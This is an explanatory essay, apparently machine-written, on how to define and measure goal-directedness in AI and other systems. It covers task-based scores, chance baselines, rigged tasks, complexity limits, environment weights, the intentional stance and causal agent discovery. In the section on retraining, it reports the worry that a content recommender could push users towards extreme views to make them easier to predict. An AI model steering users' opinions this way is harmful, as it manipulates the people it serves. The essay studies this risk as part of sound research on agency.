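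That result no longer holds when the swapped environments are included. In those, "always right" takes the robot to the left-hand end, so over all twenty environments it scores 0.3 for each task. The only thing the policy does in every environment is press the right-hand button, and a task defined that way is close to a rigged task, one that consists of whatever the policy happens to do.

### What to subtract

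The exact wording of a task affects the chance baseline. If touching the food once is enough, and starting on it counts, a random robot completes the task in about 4.4 of the first ten environments instead of 2. A robot following "two steps right, then stay" completes it in 4, slightly below chance.

Several formal accounts define success as reaching the goal at some point. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), an agent aims to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once, and it generally won't know whether it has already succeeded. *Lifeworld Analysis* summarises a model by Horswill in which a policy solves a problem if it eventually reaches a goal state, and "solves the problem and halts" if it also stays among the goal states from then on. If there is no deadline, a robot that moves at random is certain to touch the food eventually, so the baseline is 10 out of 10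 and no policy can beat it. Shimi noticed that this happens in many simple settings, so his measure of triviality depends on how long a random policy needs to reach the goal with a given probability, though he didn't know how to choose that probability.

Subtracting chance also doesn't fully deal with Goodwin's default tasks. Suppose the task is to finish in the cell where the robot started. A policy of never moving completes it in all ten environments and a random policy in about 2.9, so the idle policy scores 0.71. Most people would hesitate to call an idle robot strongly goal-directed. One solution is to add environments where something pushes the robot along the corridor. The idle policy then fails, while a policy that returns the robot to its starting cell succeeds.

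Another solution is to use a tougher baseline, the best that any fixed sequence of moves can do. In the corridor, a fixed sequence brings the robot to the same cell wherever the food is, so it can complete the food task for at most one of the two food positions from each start. "Always right" already achieves this, so it would score zero. The idle policy is itself a fixed sequence, so it would score zero for staying at home. This baseline suits the intuition that a goal-directed system responds to its surroundings, but it can be too harsh. A person leaning on a door to keep it shut has a goal, even if a heavy box would keep it shut equally well. The difference would show only if the situation changed, for example if somebody tried to get in through the window and the person moved to stop them.

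The choice between subtracting and dividing also matters. With subtraction, a perfect policy scores 0.8 for being on the food at the sixth move but only about 0.56 for touching it once, because the chance score is higher for the second task. Dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance would give 1 in both cases. Neither version is obviously right. A commenter on Shimi's post objected to his formulas, arguing that if several formulas that aren't equivalent capture an intuition equally well, nobody has understood the intuition well enough to quantify it, and each formula is only a proxy that will fail in some cases. Shimi agreed. The objection also applies to *G*, but it matters more for comparing scores on different tasks than for comparing two policies on the same task and environments, where subtracting and dividing always give the same order.

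### What a system is able to do

A robot whose left motor has failed can only move right or stay. When the food is on the left, it completes the task only if it starts there, so with normal controls it can complete at most 6 of the 10 environments. A robot that completes all six has done everything it could, but a working robot that walks to the food still gets a higher score. *G* measures how reliably a policy completes a task, so it depends on both the system's direction towards a goal and its competence.

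Goodwin already had terms for distinguishing them. He calls an agent *capable* if some agent with the same effectors (the parts that act on the world) would succeed, and *perceptive* if some agent with the same effectors and sensors would succeed. In the graded version, an agent's capability is the best expected success that its effectors allow, so the damaged robot's capability is 6 out of 10.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison between what a system does and the best it could do into a formula:

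*GD* = (actual performance − chance) / (attainable performance − chance).

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated its capabilities. The damaged robot scores 1 because it completes the task in all six environments where it is able to, although it fails in the other four.

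This correction changes what the score measures. Suppose two robots both follow "always right", but only one has a camera that shows where the food is. The robot with the camera could complete all ten environments, so it scores (5 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.375. The robot without a camera could complete at most five, so it scores 1. Yet the two robots behave identically in every environment, with the same results. The uncorrected score is better for predicting whether a robot will reach the food. The corrected score is more useful for working out whether the robot is making an effort, but it can give a score of 1 for pursuing food to a robot that can't detect food. It also needs an independent measurement of ability, and it is undefined for a stone, which can't perform above chance.

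Competence can also depend on conditions staying as the designers expected. Leaf, Adams and colleagues, in *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents*, define an agent's competency as the probability that its behaviour achieves its goal, and call an agent resilient if it still achieves the goal under disturbances that nobody anticipated. They imagine an autonomous vehicle driving home through the mountains after a delivery. A boulder blocks the road, so the vehicle drives off it and drops its empty containers to get up a steep slope. When it sinks into sand, it lets air out of its tyres and then has to adjust its steering for the softer tyres. The vehicle gets home, although it never returns to its original condition.

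In their three case studies, resilient algorithms could use many different routes to a goal, but this often meant missing the best route when nothing went wrong. The less resilient algorithm would therefore score higher in undisturbed environments if the task had a tight enough deadline. Adding disturbed environments could reverse the order. An average over both kinds would hide this, so it makes sense to report the two scores separately, as with the normal and swapped controls in the corridor.

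### One task or many

Saying that a system completes "many tasks" can mean that it completes one task in many environments or that it can carry out many different instructions. The correcting robot completes one task in twenty environments. A general-purpose household robot might fetch the post, water the plants and empty the dishwasher when asked, but fail at all three if someone moves the furniture.

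*General agents contain world models* uses the second meaning. It defines an agent through a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as an input along with the history so far and chooses the next action accordingly. The ideal agent of this kind maximises the probability of achieving each goal in a given set, in one environment. Here the goals vary and the environment stays the same, whereas in the corridor the environment varies and the goal stays the same. (The paper goes on to ask what such an agent must have learned about its environment.)

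The formal difference is smaller than it looks if each world includes the instruction, because a goal-conditioned policy can then count as directed at a single task, "do what the instruction says". For example, if a lamp that lights up either "left" or "right" replaces the food in the corridor, and the robot's task is to finish at the end shown on the lamp, the two lamp settings and five starts again make ten environments. The policy "go to the end shown on the lamp" completes the task in all ten, so the arithmetic is the same as for food.

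The robot is also directed at each instructed task, but only in environments with the matching instruction. When the lamp shows "left", the robot reliably goes to the left-hand end from every starting point. Across both lamp settings, it is no more directed at the left-hand end than at the right. So when a system takes instructions, anyone who says it has a particular goal also has to say which instructions are in force.

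Generality depends on how many different tasks a system can take on. In their work on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish a system's robustness (which changes to its environment it adapts to) from its retargetability (which changes to its goal it adapts to). A system can be narrow and still strongly goal-directed. For example, they judge that AlphaGo exceeds humans in coherence, roughly how far its decisions serve the same goal, but has far fewer choices open to it.

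### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that, unlike the approaches so far, doesn't start with a chosen task. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

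Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that knows about the change, perhaps from repeated trials, switches to left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that keeps choosing right gets it 30% of the time.

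Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents. They draw a causal graph with ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets cheese. They then add a "mechanism" variable for each one, which specifies how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one and checks whether the other changes. If the decision rule changes when the ice or the odds change, the mouse may be choosing for the sake of something its choice affects.

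To find out what the mouse values, the experimenter cuts links in the graph. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. It responds to the cheese's location even with no links leading on from the cheese, which identifies the cheese as what it values. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under their assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a correct graph for a real mouse, which sometimes responds badly.

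The timing of a change also matters. An agent can adapt to a change that it learns about before it settles on its policy, which Kenton and colleagues call a *pre-policy* intervention, but not to one that comes afterwards, which they call a *post-policy* intervention. If the experimenter moves the cheese without warning in one trial, and the mouse can only learn from earlier trials, its failure to respond isn't evidence that its behaviour isn't goal-directed.

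In the corridor, swapping the controls changes how the robot's actions affect the world. The rule "go towards the food" doesn't adapt to the swap, so it isn't an agent by the causal definition, even though it completes the task in every environment with normal controls. It presses different buttons when the food is in different places, but the rule stays the same. Reliability over a limited range of environments counts as some evidence of goal-direction under the graded score, but it doesn't count under the causal definition unless the rule itself would change if the robot's actions had different effects.

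The correcting policy is a harder case. If an experimenter treats all six moves as one decision, this policy is also a single unchanging rule, which specifies in advance what to do if the first move goes the wrong way. If the experimenter treats each move after the first as a decision made by a robot that now knows how its controls work, the rule linking the food's position to the button does change with the controls. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the model, and that the model's level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds any agents.

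*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' causal procedure for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. An experimenter can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. A definition based on tasks avoids this problem because it only requires checking which worlds come about, but someone still has to choose the task. The causal procedure can help with that choice by suggesting what the system values.

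### Adapting by retraining

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room gets too cold. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it stays the same after training.

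Under a definition based on completing tasks, whether behaviour counts as goal-directed depends on what the system includes and how long the task allows. Suppose a robot was trained with food always on the right and learned to press "right", and then someone swaps the controls. If training continues, the robot will probably learn to press "left" after enough failed runs. That is too late for the task "be on the food at the sixth move of this run", but it may be in time for "be on the food at the sixth move of the thousandth run". The world for the second task has to last a thousand runs, and the system that completes it consists of the policy and the training process together.

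MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the speed of adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They borrow Daniel Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. Adaptation can only help a system complete a task if it happens before the deadline, so retraining that takes a week can help with a task that has a month left but not with one that ends tonight.

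Retraining should therefore count, but only towards the goal-directedness of the larger system. If it counted towards the finished policy, the rock in the pipe would also count as goal-directed if a plumber stood ready to swap it for a bigger one. The rock and the plumber together would keep the pipe blocked through many changes, but the plumber would do almost all of the adapting.

Testing the policy alone can miss effects of the larger system. Kenton and colleagues discuss content recommenders, which might push users towards extreme views because that makes users easier to predict. An earlier paper by Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. But developers often build such models from past data on what users clicked. If recommendations began to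 affect people's opinions differently, the data would change, which would change the model and then the policy trained on it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with such a model, the system can be seen as influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way. Testing a frozen copy of the recommender would not reveal this, because its policy would stay the same however people's opinions responded.

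## Does the verdict depend on which tasks and environments are counted?

For any policy, however aimless, somebody can construct a task that it completes in every environment. They run the policy *π* in each environment *e* of the environment class *E*, note which world results, and collect these worlds into a set:

*T*(*π*) = {*π·e* : *e* ∈ *E*}.

This is the rigged task for *π*, and the policy can't fail at it.

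Subtracting the chance baseline doesn't solve the problem, because random action rarely lands in such a small set. Suppose the robot in the corridor looks up its six button presses in a table with a row for each combination of starting cell and food position, and somebody filled in the rows by rolling dice. If worlds record the button presses, a random policy has a 1 in 3 chance of matching each press and a 1 in 729 chance of matching all six. The dice robot therefore scores about 0.999 on the rigged task of making exactly the presses in its table, while the best possible robot scores only 0.8 on the task of being on the food. Using the best fixed sequence of moves as the baseline hardly helps. If the ten rows are all different, a fixed sequence matches only one of them, and the dice robot still scores 0.9.

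A stone scores zero on every task, as it should, because it has only one policy and a random policy would do exactly the same thing. A creature that just twitches on the ground is harder to exclude as goal-directed if it could have twitched differently.

### A limit on complexity

To exclude rigged tasks, Shimi requires a goal's shortest program to be shorter than the system's. (The length of the shortest program that produces something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.) This limit works well for the dice robot, whose table of 60 random choices among three buttons takes about 95 bits to write down. A program for the rigged task must contain those 95 bits plus code for turning button presses into worlds, so the task is more complex than the robot and doesn't count. "Be on the food" needs no table, so it counts, but the dice robot can't expect to do better than chance at it.

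No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, a limitation Shimi accepts in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*. He separates defining goal-directedness, which may involve uncomputable questions about a system's complete behaviour, from estimating it later.

The limit works less well for very simple systems. A robot with two light sensors can find a lamp in an empty room by always turning towards the brighter side, and a program for that policy needs little more than a comparison of two numbers. Whether the goal "end up at the lamp" is simpler than the policy depends on how the room is described to the program that specifies the goal. If the description begins with the lamp's coordinates, the program only has to copy them. If it lists the brightness at every point, the program has to search for the maximum, which may take more code than the robot's policy.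 The robot would then be too simple to have the goal of reaching the lamp, although it gets there in every room.

Irrelevant complexity causes the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer stores a million random digits in the dice robot, which it beeps out whenever someone shows it a certain card. This adds over three million bits to the robot's complexity, so the task of following the 95-bit table is now well below the limit. In every environment without the card, the robot completes that task and scores 0.999 again.

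The choice of programming language can also decide whether a rigged task passes, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a reward function equivalent to a rigged task, which gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Short pieces of code can convert a program for the policy into a program for this reward and back, so the two are almost equally complex. Changing the programming language changes complexities by at most a constant, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, that constant can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a built-in command for the rigged reward, the reward is simpler than the policy and passes Shimi's limit.

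Their main result is about people who act irrationally. They split a person's policy into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. With the right planner, any reward fits any policy. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or want to lose and play well. Watching the person in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it remains even for an observer who knows the whole policy. Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove it either, because the rigged reward, together with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, is among the simplest explanations, whereas a realistic account of human biases is complex.

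A definition based on tasks avoids the ambiguity by counting only completed tasks and ignoring planners. It therefore rates a beginner who tries to win at chess but keeps losing as directed at losing. That rating predicts the next game well but gets the beginner's goal wrong.

### Weighting the environments

Even for a fixed task, the score depends on how much weight each environment gets. In the corridor, let *q* be the total weight of the environments with swapped controls. "Go towards the food" scores 0.8 × (1 − *q*), while "always right" scores 0.3 for any *q*. "Go towards the food" therefore scores higher only if *q* is below 0.625.

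Equal weights are the simplest choice, and Shimi uses them. They are suitable for comparing two robots on an agreed list of tests, because anyone can check the arithmetic. But the result depends on how the list divides the possibilities. Suppose corridors with food on the left come in nine wallpapers and corridors with food on the right in only one. If each wallpaper counts as a separate environment, food on the left gets 90% of the weight. "Always right" then drops from 0.3 to −0.1, even though the wallpaper does not affect what the robot does.

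Counting every possible environment equally would avoid having to choose a list, but it would make the score useless for most tasks. For example, a machine might have two buttons, each of which either delivers food or doesn't. This gives four environments: both buttons work, only the left works, only the right works, or neither works. Pressing left, pressing right and pressing at random each get food half the time, so every policy scores zero. Adding a lamp that is either red or blue gives eight environments, but reading the lamp doesn't help, because each colour occurs equally often with each combination of working buttons.

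Theorems of this kind are called "No Free Lunch" results. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) proves one for a finite version of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's intelligence measure, and uses it to motivate a less abstract measure. When every possible response to every action has equal weight, one policy can beat another only on tasks that depend on the system's own actions, including rigged tasks.

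Legg and Hutter's original measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives more weight to simpler environments. It adds up an agent's performance *V* over all computable environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*e*)) · *V*(*π*, *e*),

where *K*(*e*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. Ten extra bits of complexity reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Over a hundred presses, "the left button always works" is much simpler than an arbitrary list of which button works when, so a system that sticks with whatever worked last time can now do better than chance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, make a similar case for learning algorithms, arguing that a universal bias of this kind lets an algorithm succeed in all interesting domains.

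Simplicity weights don't require a list of tests, which makes them attractive for theoretical comparisons between very different systems. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that they favour agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at 100 or below almost completely determine an agent's score.

The weights also depend on the programming language (in the theory's terms, the reference machine). When a system predicts a long computable sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, which matters less as the sequence continues, but the effect on a weighted score doesn't shrink. If a new language adds 100 bits to the description of one environment and none to another, the first loses nearly all its weight relative to the second. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter,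 2015) concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a machine chosen so that, for certain agents, the contributions of all environments but one cancel out.

Few people would choose such a machine, and *Universal Intelligence* reports that the ranking of some simple agents wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But "natural" is hard to define. One could allow only languages that a short program can translate into some standard language, but somebody then has to choose the standard language, as Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out.

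A third option is to weight environments by how often the system meets them. These weights are best for predicting how often a robot will reach its food next month, if next month resembles the past. But they can hide the difference the definition was meant to capture. If nobody reverses the rules of noughts and crosses, reversed games get no weight, and Shah's table player scores the same as his searching player.

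The verdict can also depend on whether the environments are drawn from the system's past or its present. Rolling into a ball protects a hedgehog from most predators but not from cars, so the hedgehog scores higher for staying alive when woods are given more weight than roads. Armstrong and Mindermann consider judging human biases by some "ancestral" set of environments, where the biases might turn out to be efficient. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

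Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In the corridor, the policy that corrects for swapped controls completes the food task in every environment where "go towards the food" does, and in some where it fails, so it scores at least as high under any weights. Such comparisons are only possible when the class of environments is limited. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments every policy is "Pareto optimal", which means that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, so no policy in that class beats another under every choice of weights.

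### Wentworth's objection to the formulas

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, was the commenter who called Shimi's formulas mere proxies. He first objected to the title, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*. A sufficient statistic summarises everything in some data that bears on a question. For example, if measurements follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre, their average contains all the information they provide about the centre. To justify his title, Shimi would have had to show that nothing about a system beyond what his formulas capture could affect how goal-directed it is. Wentworth thought Shimi hadn't even tried to show this in the post.

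Wentworth then looked at a formula for how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. It subtracts the value of the action the system chose from the value of the best available action, then divides by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8, the result is 20%. Adding 90 to every value doesn't change the ranking of the actions or the differences between them, but the values become 100 and 98, and the result falls to 2%. The formula therefore gives different answers for two ways of writing the same goal.

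Wentworth warned Shimi against just repairing this formula, because intuition also left other choices open, such as whether to use an average, a weighted average or a logarithm. He compared the resulting proxies to measuring how good an AI's actions are by counting presses of an approval button. Such proxies may work well enough until somebody optimises for them, but then they stop tracking what they were supposed to measure.

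Wentworth later developed the argument in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* with an imagined example in which the statistician Karl Pearson proposes the square of his correlation coefficient as a measure of how much information one variable contains about another. The measure has some sensible properties, but if *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and *Y* is *X* squared, the correlation is zero even though knowing *X* tells you *Y* exactly.

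Someone with a reason to manipulate the graded score *G* could do so by choosing the environments. Suppose a regulator caps a robot's score for reaching food. The manufacturer could halve the score without changing the robot by adding an equal number of corridors where every cell has food, since chance does as well as the robot there. Dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance would prevent this. But the manufacturer could instead add corridors with swapped controls, which would lower the score of a robot not corrected for the swap, with or without this division.

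Shimi conceded the point after a private conversation. He compared his intuitions to a set of equations with several solutions, accepted that presenting one of them as the solution was misleading, and started working on arguments that would leave only one. In *traps of formalization in deconfusion*, he named his own post as an example of "obsessive formalization", in which a researcher rushes to a formula and then studies it instead of the original idea. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* describes many of his ideas from the previous year as "confused and confusing". In particular, he worried that his purely behavioural account seemed to forbid using knowledge of a system's internals.

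Wentworth instead proposed formalising the concept for one application, then for others, and only then trying to unify the results. He generally expected to need at least three applications. For goal-directedness, that might mean one formula for predicting success in use, another for comparing two designs, and a third for judging effort, though the three might never be unified.

His objection is a convincing reason not to treat any particular number as the true amount of goal-directedness. It is weaker against results that don't depend on the open choices, such as the correcting robot's advantage over "go towards the food".

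### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this dependence on choices affects agency in general, and so can't be blamed on bad formulas. They start from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues with four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice:

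- **Boundary.** They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or as part of the environment.
- **Source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be acting, while a bird flapping its wings does. But a formal test for this depends on which causal variables the observer puts in the model.
- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock can be said to aim at convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling such goals out takes some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or useful explanations.
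- **Adaptation.** A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is fixed if adapting means changing the rule that connects inputs to outputs.

The four choices together are called a *reference frame*. Defining goal-directed behaviour by tasks involves most of the same choices: separating the system from its environment, naming a task, and selecting environments and a baseline.

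Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that different choices give different verdicts, not that all choices are equally good. They leave open how to select a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one criterion.

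Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They argue that if people may attribute goals to a system whenever this helps explain or predict it, different people can justifiably attribute different goals to the same system. They accept that measurement can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear, but they would rather run realistic simulations with several agents and observe how behaviour develops. Somebody would still have to choose which environments to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that people may in future use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

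One reply is that a property can be relative and still be a matter of fact. A passenger sitting in a train may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, and anyone who knows which frame is meant can check either figure. In the same way, once the policy, the task, the environments, their weights and the baseline are stated, *G* has one value, and any disagreement about it comes from a mistake in arithmetic or observation. MacDermott and colleagues already take this approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where they measure goal-directedness relative to a stated utility function, a class of such functions or a set of variables.

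A perfect score on a rigged task is uninformative because the policy itself determined the task, just as the fact that every object is at rest relative to itself doesn't show that nothing moves. A score is more informative if somebody chose the task without looking at the policy's behaviour in the test environments, because then the policy could have failed. This rule doesn't depend on program lengths or languages, but it only tells investigators how to choose tasks and doesn't classify the tasks themselves as genuine or rigged.

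But no rule converts a score over one environment class into a score over another, whereas you can calculate the passenger's speed relative to the track if you know their speed relative to the train and the train's speed relative to the track. Both "go towards the food" and the correcting policy score 0.8 with normal controls, but with swapped controls the first scores zero and the second still scores 0.8. To find a policy's score over a different environment class, you have to run new tests or know more about the policy.

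When people ask how fast a car is going, they mean relative to the road. They often share a similar default for goals. Most people who say that a dog is trying to get out of a room would agree on roughly what counts as out and which obstacles are fair tests. People may not agree on such things for an unfamiliar system, and then "is it goal-directed?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies the goal and the environment.

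The reply answers the claim that a relative measure can't be objective, but when a system completes many tasks, it doesn't identify which of them is its goal. If a mouse would do equally well at "reach the cheese" and "reach something yellow" in every environment in the class, the definition gives no reason to call one of them its real goal.

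## How does the definition compare with the intentional stance?

When a mouse completes several tasks equally well, an observer could try to identify its goal by asking which task is most useful for predicting its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) bases a theory of beliefs and goals on prediction. He describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this, roughly, when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium.

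An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Under Dennett's rules, the observer starts by assuming that the system believes the truths that matter to it and that it could have learned from experience, and that it has basic desires such as survival, food and comfort. To attribute a false belief or a strange desire, the observer must explain how the system came to have it.

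Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He considers this an objective fact about the system, but one that an observer can detect only by using the strategy and seeing how well it works. It works on people, birds, clams and chess computers. For example, an observer can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would then lose its rook. The strategy even works on lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as always wanting the best way to ground but sometimes getting tricked into taking the second-best.

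An observer taking the intentional stance asks what best predicts the behaviour, while one using the task account asks what the behaviour brings about. The two accounts are most similar in a passage from the same essay reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, where Dennett describes patterns in human affairs that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations". An outcome that survives perturbations comes about in many environments.

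### Bennett's unity condition

Many people don't accept that a thermostat wants anything, and Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks their objection has some merit. Physics can explain each thing an animal does, usually more precisely than its wants can, so we need a reason to prefer the intentional explanation. Bennett's reason is that it can unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal may get food by running, digging or swimming, in response to many different sights and smells. An observer who knows that it wants food can predict that it will go after a rabbit without knowing which muscles it will use.

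Bennett contrasts this animal with a sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Everything the creature does can be described as a response to a stimulus. Before attributing a desire for food to an animal, Bennett requires a class of environments and a class of movements. The best description of what the environments share is that the animal can do something in each of them to get food. The movements share only that they get it. This is very nearly the task account, with getting food as the task.

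Bennett's version also allows for failure. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark may still be after flies, so he replaces the actual environment with a "comparison set" of similar environments where food is available. The movement counts as food-seeking if it would probably succeed in those. The task account could borrow this idea by including in its environment class the situations that the animal can't tell apart from the one it is in.

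The two accounts differ on the chameleon in Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. The chameleon catches flies wherever they land, so it scores well on the task of catching flies. But Bennett denies that it wants the fly if one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's direction. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, any creature with only one way of catching flies would lack the desire. Bennett replied that intuition doesn't support attributing the desire to a creature if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, and that a creature responding to many kinds of clue would pass his test even if it had only one way of catching flies.

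His condition is partly mechanistic because it depends on whether a single mechanism exists, regardless of whether anyone knows about it. A behavioural definition can often give the same result if it includes more environments. For example, a chameleon with only that mechanism would probably keep shooting its tongue at a fly behind glass, even if there were a way round the glass.

### Agents and devices

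Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by what it is trying to optimise. If the two explanations start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / [*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)].

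The paper first discusses three of Dennett's examples informally. A stone that falls along a parabola doesn't seem to want to reach the ground, because that desire wouldn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network only reacts to the board, as it can choose strong moves without searching ahead. But "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than a list of the network's weights, which is a strong reason to take the intentional stance towards it.

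In experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation covers systems that react to their own last move and to what is in front of them. The agent explanation covers systems that head for one of the balloons by the shortest route but make some mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

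| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

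The difference of 6.85 for the straight run means that path is about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The switching path counts as an agent's only if agents can change goals. If they have to keep one goal throughout, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the device explanation becomes more probable.

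The calculation gives a 92% probability that the random walker is a device, but only because it considers just two explanations. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would give 138.63, better than either explanation.

The task account differs from the intentional stance on the triangle that turns at walls. If the triangle never bumps into a wall, it completes the task of not bumping into walls in every grid where it can turn in time, whereas a random walker would soon fail. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think a simple reactive rule removes the appearance of agency. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals in their agent explanation. Even if it had been, the reactive rule would probably have explained the behaviour better, since it predicts which way the triangle turns and a desire to avoid walls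 does not.

Orseau and colleagues also considered a more general version in which the devices include every computable rule and shorter programs count for more. Some of those programs can run an agent's reasoning, so the agent explanation can outscore the device explanation only by a limited margin, however long the evidence continues. They suggest penalising slow programs too, but then everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose, for example, counting the length of an agent's goal twice.

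### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the device with a simpler baseline, uniform random choice. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function *U* than by assuming that it chooses at random.

To make such predictions, MacDermott and his co-authors need a model of an agent that may not be very good at pursuing *U*. For each average utility that the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The idea is to assume nothing about the agent except its goal and its level of success. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the real policy *π*:

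MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *π′* of *E* [ Σ ( log *π′*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *π′* ranges over the most random policies, *d* is the option the system chooses when it observes *s*, and *n* is the number of options it has. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and *E* is the average over what *π* does.

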